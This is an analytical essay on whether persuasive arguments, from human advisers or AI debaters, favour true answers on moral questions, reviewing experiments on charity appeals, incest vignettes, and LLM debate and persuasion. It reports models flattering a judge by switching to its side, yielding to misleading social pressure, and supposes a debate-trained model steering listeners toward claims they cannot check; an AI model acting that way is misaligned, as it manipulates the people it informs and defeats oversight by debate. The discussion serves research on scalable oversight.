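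People who had judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.59 about six hours later. In a second experiment, Horne and colleagues compared random pairs of people, one from each group. The person who had not read about the transplant rated the principle higher about 80% of the time, both immediately and after the delay, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among people who first rated the principle hours later, the figure was 67%, which makes it less likely that participants merely wanted to look consistent with an answer they had just given.

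Only 67 of the 195 people in the first experiment came back for the second part, and only 117 of 373 stayed in the second experiment. Those who returned had not given the principle reliably different ratings from those who dropped out, but the size of the effect is uncertain because so many people left.

The experiment is useful because the strength of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A single exception refutes a principle with "always" in it, whatever one's moral theory. But Horne and colleagues did not include a weak counterexample, such as an equally gruesome case that is compatible with the principle, so the gruesomeness may account for part of the effect. They also acknowledge that some participants may not have had killing in mind when they agreed to "whatever means necessary". Those people would have been clarifying a belief, not giving one up. A person can also remove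 the inconsistency by deciding that the surgeon should operate, since consistency requires giving up one of the two judgments but doesn't settle which.

Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that longer teaching can also change people's views, by making students trust their intuitions less. Deliberation was associated with greater confidence rather than with changes of view. Whether students benefited from trusting their intuitions less depends on how good those intuitions were.

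### Arguments for giving to charity

Unlike changing one's opinion of Julie and Mark, donating to charity costs money. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared philosophical arguments for giving with stories about children whom charities had helped. Online participants read an argument, a story, both or a neutral text. In three of the four experiments, they then had a 10% chance of winning $10 and decided in advance how much of it to donate.

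*Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes the first experiment with real money. Participants donated about $4 if they had read either a passage from a school physics textbook or an argument, in the style of the philosopher Peter Singer, that it is wrong not to prevent suffering when you can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important. Those who had read the true story of Mamtha, a girl whose family a charity helped to free from slavery in a sand mine, donated about $5. Adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference. In later experiments, with roughly 200 to 300 people per condition, every story raised donations but only some of the arguments did.

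Schwitzgebel wrote in the magazine Nautilus that he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wondered whether the early arguments were not very good, so they held a contest for a better one. The rules excluded stories, real people and vivid description. They received 90 entries, mostly from philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports two experiments with these entries. In the first, 2,161 people read either a control text or one of five promising entries, and the arguments raised donations by about $1. In the second, 8,982 people each read one of the 90 entries.

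The more successful arguments mentioned children, said what a donation would achieve, or stressed that a small sacrifice could do a lot of good. *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) reports a simpler, preliminary analysis of the same data, in which donations averaged $3.76 for arguments that mentioned children and $3.26 for those that did not. Arguments that answered specific objections raised slightly less ($3.29) than those that did not ($3.45).

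These figures are hard to interpret as a response to the quality of the arguments. A large benefit at a small cost is a reason to give, but mentioning children may work by calling up an image. Answering objections ought to make an argument better, though it may have raised doubts that readers had not had. The features also tended to occur together, so the simple comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Appeals to equality ranked first on Schwitzgebel's list, based on four arguments, but did poorly in the fuller analysis.

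The most successful of the 90 arguments raised $4.88 on average. It ended with the claim that $5 can save a life by providing a mosquito net to a child in a malarial area. Most nets don't save a life, so the claim makes saving a life sound far cheaper than it is. The argument may have succeeded partly because of this premise, its most misleading one.

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, combined Singer's argument with the idea behind the strong defence of Julie and Mark. They told readers, in effect, that evolution explains why we care more about nearby victims, and that this is no reason to neglect distant ones. The argument raised donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an emotional appeal based on an image. So reasoning that did little to change judgments of incest in Brno may have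 more influence where people's views are less fixed, although the experiment didn't test the evolutionary part of the argument separately.

None of these charity experiments compared a good argument with a deliberately bad one. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) came closest in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*. In three preregistered experiments on cash transfers to poor people, a recipient's story raised the most money, but a Singer-style argument and a set of figures from an evaluation of the programme also raised more than a control text. Vieira and colleagues then varied the figures, and average donations were roughly the same whether the figures described a highly effective programme or one that had barely helped anybody.

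The figures persuaded people regardless of what they showed, so readers appear to have responded to seeing figures without evaluating them. They may have been unable to interpret the figures, because someone who sees the results of one programme may have nothing to compare them with. That would be a gap in their knowledge more than indifference to reasons. The effect on donations would still be the same, and a charity with poor results could exploit it.

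### Who decides that an argument is strong?

Psychologists often judge the strength of arguments by asking ordinary readers to rate them. *The paradox of argument strength* gives a non-moral example, whether young adults should have full-body health checks. In a preliminary test, 55 students rated 21 arguments from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). Early detection of heart disease scored 4.55, and the chance to see inside a hospital scored 1.47. But students may rate an argument as strong because it persuades them. If the arguments rated strong then persuade other students, this may show only that the same arguments tend to persuade students.

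Using more varied raters helps less than one might hope. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* covers 216 moral opinions and eight kinds of argument, such as appeals to fairness or liberty. People on the left and right in Britain agreed almost perfectly about which kinds of argument applied to which opinions, as did older and younger people. Ratings like these therefore don't just reflect one party's politics, but everyone could share the same mistake, and an argument of the right kind for an opinion can still be a bad one.

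Philosophers have more practice at finding hidden premises and shifts of meaning, but irrelevant factors can still influence them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read moral cases affected their judgments, as it did other people's. Philosophers also disagree about which moral premises are plausible. A philosopher who thinks distance makes no difference to our duties will rate Singer's argument more highly than one who thinks we owe our own children far more than strangers. Their ratings would then partly reflect their moral conclusions, and the experiment would measure whether the public agrees with the philosophers on the panel.

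Raters can check whether an argument is formally valid without any moral opinions, but validity gives the wrong ranking for Julie and Mark. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The weak argument starts from the absurd premise that there is nothing wrong with trying something once, and validly concludes that Julie and Mark, who tried it once, did nothing wrong. The strong argument is not valid as it stands, because it leaves out a premise linking the evolutionary origin of a feeling to what the feeling can justify. Anyone can also make a bad argument valid by adding the premise "if all this is true, then so is my conclusion". To mark such arguments down, a rater has to judge whether their premises are true. When the premises are moral ones, she needs some of the moral answers that the test was meant to do without.

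Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by varying something that people on every side treat as a merit or a defect. Donors who disagree about how much they owe to strangers can agree that a programme that works is a better cause than one that barely works. The comparison by Vieira and colleagues is therefore more informative than one based on ratings, though it covers only the factual part of a moral argument. People also recognise contradiction as a defect, whatever their moral views.

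### Varying only the reasoning

The two defences of Julie and Mark are about 115 words each, so length can't explain any difference in their effects. But the weak one's conclusion is that the pair did nothing wrong, while the strong one's is only that disgust is not enough to show that they did. A reader could accept the whole strong argument and still condemn them for another reason, such as the risk to their family. The weak argument also includes advice that reluctant brothers and sisters try sex at least once, which may repel people. Because every participant read one of the two arguments, we couldn't tell from even a large gap between the groups whether the strong argument had persuaded people or the weak one had put them off.

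A better experiment would start with one argument and weaken a single step. An adviser might tell the man with the will to support a charity for the blind because earlier bequests restored many people's sight. In the weaker version, the adviser would tell him to support it because earlier bequests came from a great many people. The conclusion, length and tone are the same, but the second reason is much worse. Other readers could confirm that both versions are equally easy to read, since ease of reading alone can make a claim more believable. The experimenter would need many such pairs, because any one pair may differ in some way she hasn't noticed.

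She would also need a group that reads no argument, because some of the people who read one would have changed their answers anyway. Rehren (2020) found that people's moral judgments change over time in ways that reasons don't easily explain. The incest experiments tested bad arguments without such a group. The charity experiments had one, but they didn't include any deliberately bad arguments.

Lengthening an argument to match other texts can weaken it. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors added several paragraphs to their Singer-style argument, partly to make it as long as the stories. Matthew Lindauer, who wrote the contest's winning entry with Singer, objected in a comment on Schwitzgebel's 2022 post that the addition was repetitive and could sound like a scolding. Schwitzgebel accepted that it might have put people off. Shortening the stories instead would have avoided the padding but might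 have made them worse.

### Strong arguments for false conclusions

Suppose that a well-designed experiment did find that good moral arguments persuade people more than bad ones. Truth would benefit only if its side had more of the good arguments. Let s again be the share of persuaders for the true conclusion who find a strong argument, and let r be the share of persuaders for the false one who do. Then

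truth advantage = (s − r) × (d − a).

In logic puzzles, nobody arguing for a falsehood has a strong argument (r = 0), if only sound arguments count as strong. Strong arguments on moral questions are seldom proofs, so both sides may have some. Suppose listeners reject 60% of weak arguments and 20% of strong ones. If 50% of persuaders for the truth find a strong argument and 30% of persuaders for the falsehood do, truth has an advantage of 8 percentage points. If both shares are 50%, neither side has an advantage. If the shares are 50% and 70%, falsehood has an advantage of 8 points. The listeners are equally discerning in all three cases. Experiments on argument strength can estimate how discerning listeners are (d − a), but not how much more often persuaders for the truth find strong arguments (s − r), because that requires knowing which moral conclusions are true.

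A persuader's motives may raise r. Mercier and Sperber describe how Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal and owned nearly two hundred slaves, used his learning to argue against immediate emancipation. People with an interest in a false moral conclusion and the education to defend it may produce better arguments than people with neither.

Mercier and Sperber suggest that adults' answers can serve as an answer key for at least some moral questions, those on which adults agree and children don't. In one of Jean Piaget's stories, John opens a door and smashes six cups that he could not have known were behind it. In another, David breaks one cup while trying to take sweets when his mother is out. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen found that most nine-year-olds thought John was naughtier. When two children who disagreed talked it over, they were five times more likely to settle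 on David.

The result probably does show an advantage for the better answer, but the experiment measures movement towards what adults already think. If someone had run it among the planters of Jefferson's Virginia, with a question about slavery and their opinions as the answer key, a child who talked a friend out of accepting slavery would have counted as misleading him.

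## Applying the test to questions of value

Suppose the man with the will asks his adviser why he should trust the conclusion their conversation led him to. She might argue as follows:

1. On questions with known answers, the procedure has a truth advantage.
2. The features that produce this advantage are also present when the question is about value.
3. Questions of value have something to be right about.
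4. So when the procedure persuades somebody of an answer to a question of value, this is evidence that the answer is right.

The first premise is true of some procedures and false of others. Truth had a large advantage in debates about unfamiliar stories when software verified the quotations, but none when GPT-4o argued about conspiracy theories and was free to invent evidence. The adviser therefore needs results for the kind of conversation she had. But Sudhir and colleagues warn that procedures that do well in such experiments may do so only where somebody knows the answers, and she needs the second premise to rule that out.

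### Which features carry over

Scott Alexander thought truth's advantage extends to values. In a passage quoted on LessWrong, he expected the good side in an ideal debate to have stronger evidence, more experts and "more compelling moral principles". Evidence and experts help with the facts, but how compelling a moral principle is depends on the listener, and may depend on how they grew up.

**Knowledge that resists falsehood.** Truth's advantage among confident listeners probably came from people who knew why their answer was right. There may be moral knowledge of this kind. Hardly anyone could be persuaded that it is fine to torture a child for fun. But people have held just as firmly to moral views that now seem terrible, and we can't look up the answer to tell which firmly held views are knowledge.

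In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) compared the two kinds of question directly by testing nine language models. The models answered two-option questions, then answered again after reading that experts or most people favoured one option. For the moral questions, "right" means matching the labels in a published dataset.

| Questions | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge | Right answers abandoned after a misleading nudge |
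|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can tell good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones. On moral questions, asking the models to reason first raised the rates at which they yielded to good and bad pressure to about 51% each, and telling them to ignore other people's opinions lowered both rates to about 17%, so neither instruction helped the models distinguish the two kinds of pressure.

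The moral result is less informative than it looks, because 50.3% is what guessing would give. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, nudges should change them about equally often whether they are labelled right or wrong. GPT-4o scored 84.7% on the factual questions and 48.6% on the moral ones, and its moral score is low enough to suggest a fault in the questions or labels. The factual advantage is also inconsistent across models, since three of the nine showed the reverse. The nudges contained no reasons, so the experiment can't show how models would respond to moral arguments.

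An opponent can expose a false statistic or a contradiction in a moral argument as well as in any other, but may not be able to show that a moral premise is false. If the adviser assumes that distance makes no difference to what we owe people, an opponent can point to that assumption, but this won't help a listener who can't tell whether it is false. The problem differs from that of an obfuscated argument, where nobody can find the bad step, because here everybody can see the step but they disagree about whether it is bad.

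**Demonstrable steps.** The person with the right answer to a logic puzzle can demonstrate it because the group shares a system for finding answers. People arguing about morality share logic and a dislike of contradiction, but no agreed way of weighing one consideration against another. Becoming more consistent may not be enough. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a language model's moral judgement by rewarding it for better arguments, as the model itself rated them. Its judgements became more consistent but no better on separate tests. (Somebody had to decide the right answers to those tests, too.)

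People stopped trusting a bad adviser only when the researchers told them the right answers. The man can later find out whether a charity did what his adviser promised, and so learn whether she is reliable about charities. He may also come to regret his decision, but that could mean either that he chose wrongly or that somebody else has since persuaded him to change his mind.

Requiring GPT-4o to make only accurate statements gave truth an advantage on conspiracy theories because the model could recognise many falsehoods. A similar rule could cover what the adviser says about malaria or the cost of a mosquito net. But to cover her claims about what he owes to strangers, whoever wrote the rule would have to decide which claims were accurate, and the procedure would then tend to return the rule-writer's opinions. Accurate facts also leave room for framing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI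 Debate* (2026) points out that a person can verify the right proposition and still come away with the interpretation the AI system chose for them. For example, the adviser could truthfully describe the same bequest as saving lives abroad or as taking a house from his daughter.

### Whether to eat meat

These features apply to some parts of a moral question and not to others. An argument about eating meat, for example, includes factual claims about whether chickens suffer in the conditions farmers keep them in, and whether farmers raise fewer chickens if one person stops buying them. Some of these claims are hard to assess, as many factual claims are, but evidence bears on them.

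The argument also includes claims about consistency. Someone who eats pigs but would never eat a dog needs to identify a relevant difference between the two animals. If she says that animals matter less because they are less intelligent, an opponent can ask whether the same is true of human babies. She can restore consistency by giving up pork or by deciding that eating dogs is acceptable.

Two people could agree on every fact, hold consistent views, and still disagree about some questions of value. They might differ on how much a chicken's suffering counts against a person's enjoyment of a meal, or on whether a farmer wrongs an animal by killing it painlessly after a good life.

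*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) explains why we can't examine all our value judgements at once. We can test a value judgement only against the facts and our other value judgements, so although we can examine each one in turn, we have to hold some of the others fixed while we do.

A listener should therefore give different weight to different parts of her change of mind. Suppose a woman thinks that eating chicken is wrong if and only if chickens suffer badly on farms and their suffering outweighs her enjoyment. She gives each condition an independent 50% chance, so she is 25% confident that eating chicken is wrong. An adviser then convinces her of both. Suppose his success doubles the odds that the claim about suffering is true, but is no evidence about the weighing, because he could have persuaded her either way. She should now be 67% confident that chickens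 suffer badly and still 50% confident about the weighing, so she should be 33% confident that eating chicken is wrong, though she may well feel 95% sure.

In a real conversation she might not know which part of her view had changed. A film of a chicken shed gives her information and also makes the suffering vivid, which could change how much she thinks it matters. Experimenters could find out which part changed by asking people, before and after the film, to rate the factual claims separately from how much the suffering matters.

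### Is there anything to be right about?

Philosophers disagree about the third premise. *Moral realists* accept it in its strongest form. Street defines realism about value as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. If realism is correct, a truth advantage on moral questions would mean that such truths are easier to argue for than falsehoods. Something would have to connect those truths with listeners' reactions. Students resist falsehoods about balloons because they have seen balloons or learned some physics, but it is unclear what plays that role for moral truths.

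Street thinks realists can't give a good answer. Natural selection, she argues, has had an enormous indirect influence on what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. One of her examples of a judgement that evolution explains well is that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, which the man with the will believed at the start. If people had evolved more like social insects, with a strong urge to serve the whole community, they would probably have judged such matters very differently.

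Realists must then say how evolution's influence on our judgements relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, our judgements would be near the truth only by extraordinary luck. If they are related, the obvious explanation is that seeing moral truths helped our ancestors to survive. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Caring for one's children leads to more surviving children whether or not one ought to care for them, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation.

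She also considers the reply that reflection can correct the boat's course. She answers that reflection has to use some value judgements to assess others, and evolution has influenced all of them. If they began unrelated to the truth, checking them against each other would not be a reliable way to correct them. In the model of argument used earlier, listeners would then reject true moral premises about as often as false ones. The advantage that truth has on checkable questions would not extend to moral ones, however carefully people listened.

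Street acknowledges that her argument depends on speculation about evolution, and other philosophers have challenged the argument. Artiga (2015) defends the idea that evolution led us towards moral truths in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the main objections to it all fail. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that if the argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, which is much harder to give up. Graber (2012) turns the dilemma against anti-realists in *Medusa's Gaze Reflected*.

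Even if the reply about reasons for belief saves realism, it doesn't give the adviser what she needs. Whatever the right theory of reasons is, experimenters can check people's conclusions about balloons against what balloons do, but they have no similar way to check conclusions about what the man owes to strangers. The man also can't use Street's argument to dismiss only his old view. If an evolutionary explanation discredits favouring one's children, it also threatens the judgement that suffering is bad, which the adviser's case depends on.

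Street argues against realism, but the third premise doesn't require it. On some views, what a person should value depends on what she would endorse after *ideal reflection*, for instance if she knew all the relevant facts and had resolved her inconsistencies. She can be wrong about this now, so a procedure can bring her closer to the right answer. A truth advantage would mean that the procedure moves people towards what they would ideally endorse more easily than away from it. Such an advantage is easier to explain on these views than under realism, because a good conversation and ideal reflection both work on the listener's own judgements. These views also remove the worry that her tools for reflection are contaminated, since the right answer is whatever those tools would produce if she used them well.

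But what counts as using them well? In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She might call it brainwashing before reading it, and afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. Does her ideal reflection include reading the novel?

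Carlsmith finds no satisfactory way to decide how a person should reflect on her values. Full information isn't enough, because her values might depend on the order in which she learned things, and because information alone can't settle a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. She could go by her present opinions about how to reflect, but these may conflict, and by that standard she couldn't be wrong about them. Going by the opinions she would have after ideal reflection would be circular. Her approval of the process afterward wouldn't be enough either, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

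The idea of a truth advantage makes less sense wherever different kinds of ideal reflection would lead to different answers. If the man would favour strangers after one kind of reflection and his children after another, there is no single correct answer for the procedure to lead him to. An experimenter could avoid this by defining ideal reflection as two hours with this adviser, but then the procedure would pass the test by definition, and passing would not show that it was reliable.

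Carlsmith allows that different kinds of reflection may still agree on a great deal. For example, few plausible ideal versions of anybody would devote their lives to eating bricks. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, also thinks that such views produce too many ideal selves to give definite advice, but argues that they can solve this by fixing the perspective from which a person compares those selves' recommendations. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing them. If so, the conversation can inform the man's choice, but its persuasiveness can't show that he chose correctly.

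On a third group of views, no answer about how much a chicken's suffering counts is correct, even relative to what somebody would ideally endorse, so changing one's mind about it makes one neither more nor less correct. The woman can still be wrong about whether chickens suffer, and a truth advantage on that question would mean the same thing as it does for balloons.

### Arguing both sides without an answer key

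An experimenter who doesn't know the right answer to a moral question can still have persuaders argue each side to similar groups of people and see which side wins more easily. Carlsmith's essay suggests one reason to try this. He proposes that if a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, this counts against its legitimacy. But he notes that people grow attached to whichever town they were raised in, which seems innocent, and that a message can work because of its content and still mislead people.

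Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, ran an experiment of roughly this kind. They asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from moral rules and the other from total well-being. The researchers used the answers to estimate separately how strongly each person was inclined to follow rules and to maximise well-being.

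Each version strengthened only the inclination it argued for, and the standardised effects were equal. In both groups, the change accounted for 43% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Two weeks later, the figures were 28% for rules and 32% for well-being. We would expect a tie if the conversations changed minds without favouring the truth, but also if one side was right and the model argued less well for it. The two inclinations are also on different scales, and nobody judged the dilemmas a second time without first talking to a chatbot, so the conversations may not have changed the two inclinations equally.

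Other experiments have found one side more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on two policy issues, every model shifted people's views more when arguing for the policy, the more Democratic position, than when arguing against it. The researchers say the models may have argued better for that side, or the participants may have been more open to it.

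Suppose a language model tells a hundred people that the man should give to strangers, and another hundred that he should leave everything to his children. It persuades 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. Either of the two explanations could account for this result even if neither claim was right.

In the first, the persuader is biased. Suppose that good arguments persuade 70% of listeners and poor ones 30%, whichever side they support. If training has made the model better at defending generosity to strangers, perhaps 75% of its arguments for generosity are good, but 25% of its arguments against it are. It will then persuade 60% of the listeners who hear the case for generosity (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%) and 40% of those who hear the case against it.

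In the second case, one answer was more plausible beforehand. If 60% of people already favoured giving to strangers, a persuader who said nothing would get the same 60 to 40 result.

A group that hears no persuader would reveal this simple form of prior plausibility but not a subtler one. Listeners might be evenly divided about the will and still find one side's premises more familiar, because of their religion or what they learned at school. The arguments would then have a real effect, and that side's arguments would have a larger one, for reasons unconnected with truth.

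Models seem to put unequal effort into different sides. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), eleven models argued for and against positions on contested topics. When the raters' scores favoured one side, it was the "pro" side 11.5 times as often as the "con" side. The models also hedged more on the con side and refused to argue for it nearly three times as often, though most of the refusals came from three models. In spoken conversations reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model moved people towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, even without instructions to persuade them. The researchers suggest that positions that match a model's training may get more coherent arguments "regardless of merit".

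### Models arguing for what they already favoured

Carro, Mester and colleagues looked for persuader bias on questions with no answer key in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025). Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models for their views several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave stable answers. The models then argued with each other in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

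All four were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. The same was true in consultancies. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing for what one doesn't believe.

But the judge may already have favoured the same sides as the debaters. Language models learn from similar text, and many of the dilemmas were easy. One was whether a court judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A model that argues against the bribe is defending its own view, but also one that nearly any judge of the debate would hold beforehand and that is probably correct. So the result could reflect persuader bias, prior plausibility, truth, or a mixture of these.

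Two other findings from the same experiment favour prior plausibility. In debates where both sides argued simultaneously, the judge heard each question debated 24 times, by different models on different sides, and chose the same answer in 84.5% of cases on average. A judge who tossed a coin would give its more frequent answer only about 58% of the time. The choice of debater therefore mattered much less than the question. And when Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare individual arguments, it rated those *against* a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. We would expect the opposite if models won because they argued better for what they believed. The researchers suggest that deception takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Another possibility is that an unpopular side needs better arguments and still loses.

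The experiment also shows that a two-sided test has to control for speaking order, how sides are assigned, and what the debaters are told about the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second. When the models could choose a side and read that the judge held opinions opposed to their own, they often switched to the judge's side, so if persuaders chose their sides, their choices would reflect flattery as well as belief. At least in the debates where they took turns, the models were also told to convince this opinionated judge. The actual judge had no such opinions, so arguments designed for a vindictive listener may have failed to persuade it.

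A model judge can't replace people either. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between what models judged persuasive and what had changed people's minds. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotion, than people did.

### Separating the explanations

The experimenter can learn more by changing the persuaders and the listeners. Suppose giving to strangers wins 60 to 40, and the lead has a single cause.

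| Change to the experiment | Persuader bias | Prior plausibility | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaders who lean the other way | Lead reverses | Lead remains | Lead remains |
| Listeners with opposite starting views | Lead remains | Lead reverses | Arguments for strangers still move people further |
| Listeners who hear the conclusion without arguments | Lead disappears | Lead mostly remains | Lead mostly disappears |

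Persuaders who lean the other way may be hard to find. In *Clash of Languages*, all eleven models favoured the pro side, and on every topic political neutrality varied more between languages than between models. Replacing one company's model with another's might therefore change very little. It would be better to include people who sincerely hold each view, and to run the conversations in several languages.

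The experimenter also has to measure participants' starting views, as Carro and colleagues did in their later experiment on technological developments, instead of guessing them from nationality or religion. On a moral question, she should ask about the premises as well as the conclusion.

If one side kept its lead through all these changes, neither explanation alone would account for it. The lead could still come from a bias that everybody shares. On Street's account evolution has given us several, and experimenters can't rule them out by recruiting listeners who evolved differently. The winning side might also be easier to explain in five minutes. These possibilities matter most under realism. If the right answer is instead what people would endorse after ideal reflection, a shared tendency may be part of what makes it right, and if people with opposite starting views moved in the same direction,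 that would be fairly direct evidence of where reflection leads.

Experimenters could learn how far to trust such a result by first trying the method on questions with checkable answers. They could take a common misconception, hide the correct answer from whoever analyses the data, and see whether the analyst picks the true side. If popular errors often survived every change of persuader and listener, surviving those changes would do little to support a moral view.

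### For and against trusting the procedure

Much of a typical moral disagreement is about facts and consistency, and the best case for the procedure starts there. A man who doesn't know what his money could do abroad, or who has never noticed that he already accepts duties to some strangers, can improve his judgement about the will without resolving the remainder. A procedure with a truth advantage on such matters makes that more likely. If he ignored the adviser, he would still rely on judgements shaped by evolution and his upbringing, but with fewer facts and less criticism. He also doesn't have to settle the dispute about realism first. If there is nothing to be right about, he can't get the remainder wrong by listening, so his decision whether to listen should depend only on the other possibilities.

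The best argument against it is that an adviser can earn trust on claims people can check, then use that trust to persuade them of claims they can't. Suppose the man checks everything he can and finds that the charity exists, the figures are right, and she has caught him in a real contradiction. He then relaxes, just as she reaches the claim he can't check, which is how much his children's comfort counts against a stranger's life. Training a model to win such conversations would reward it for moving every disagreement to a claim the listener can't check, just as training a debater to win rewards it for steering towards statements its judge gets wrong.

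One popular model could also push millions of people the same way, whereas the influence of human advisers with different opinions would partly cancel out. Tests on checkable questions might still show a large truth advantage. If the model were wrong about what people owe to strangers, the people it had persuaded would agree with each other, and researchers who took their agreement as a sign of good reflection would count the error as a success.
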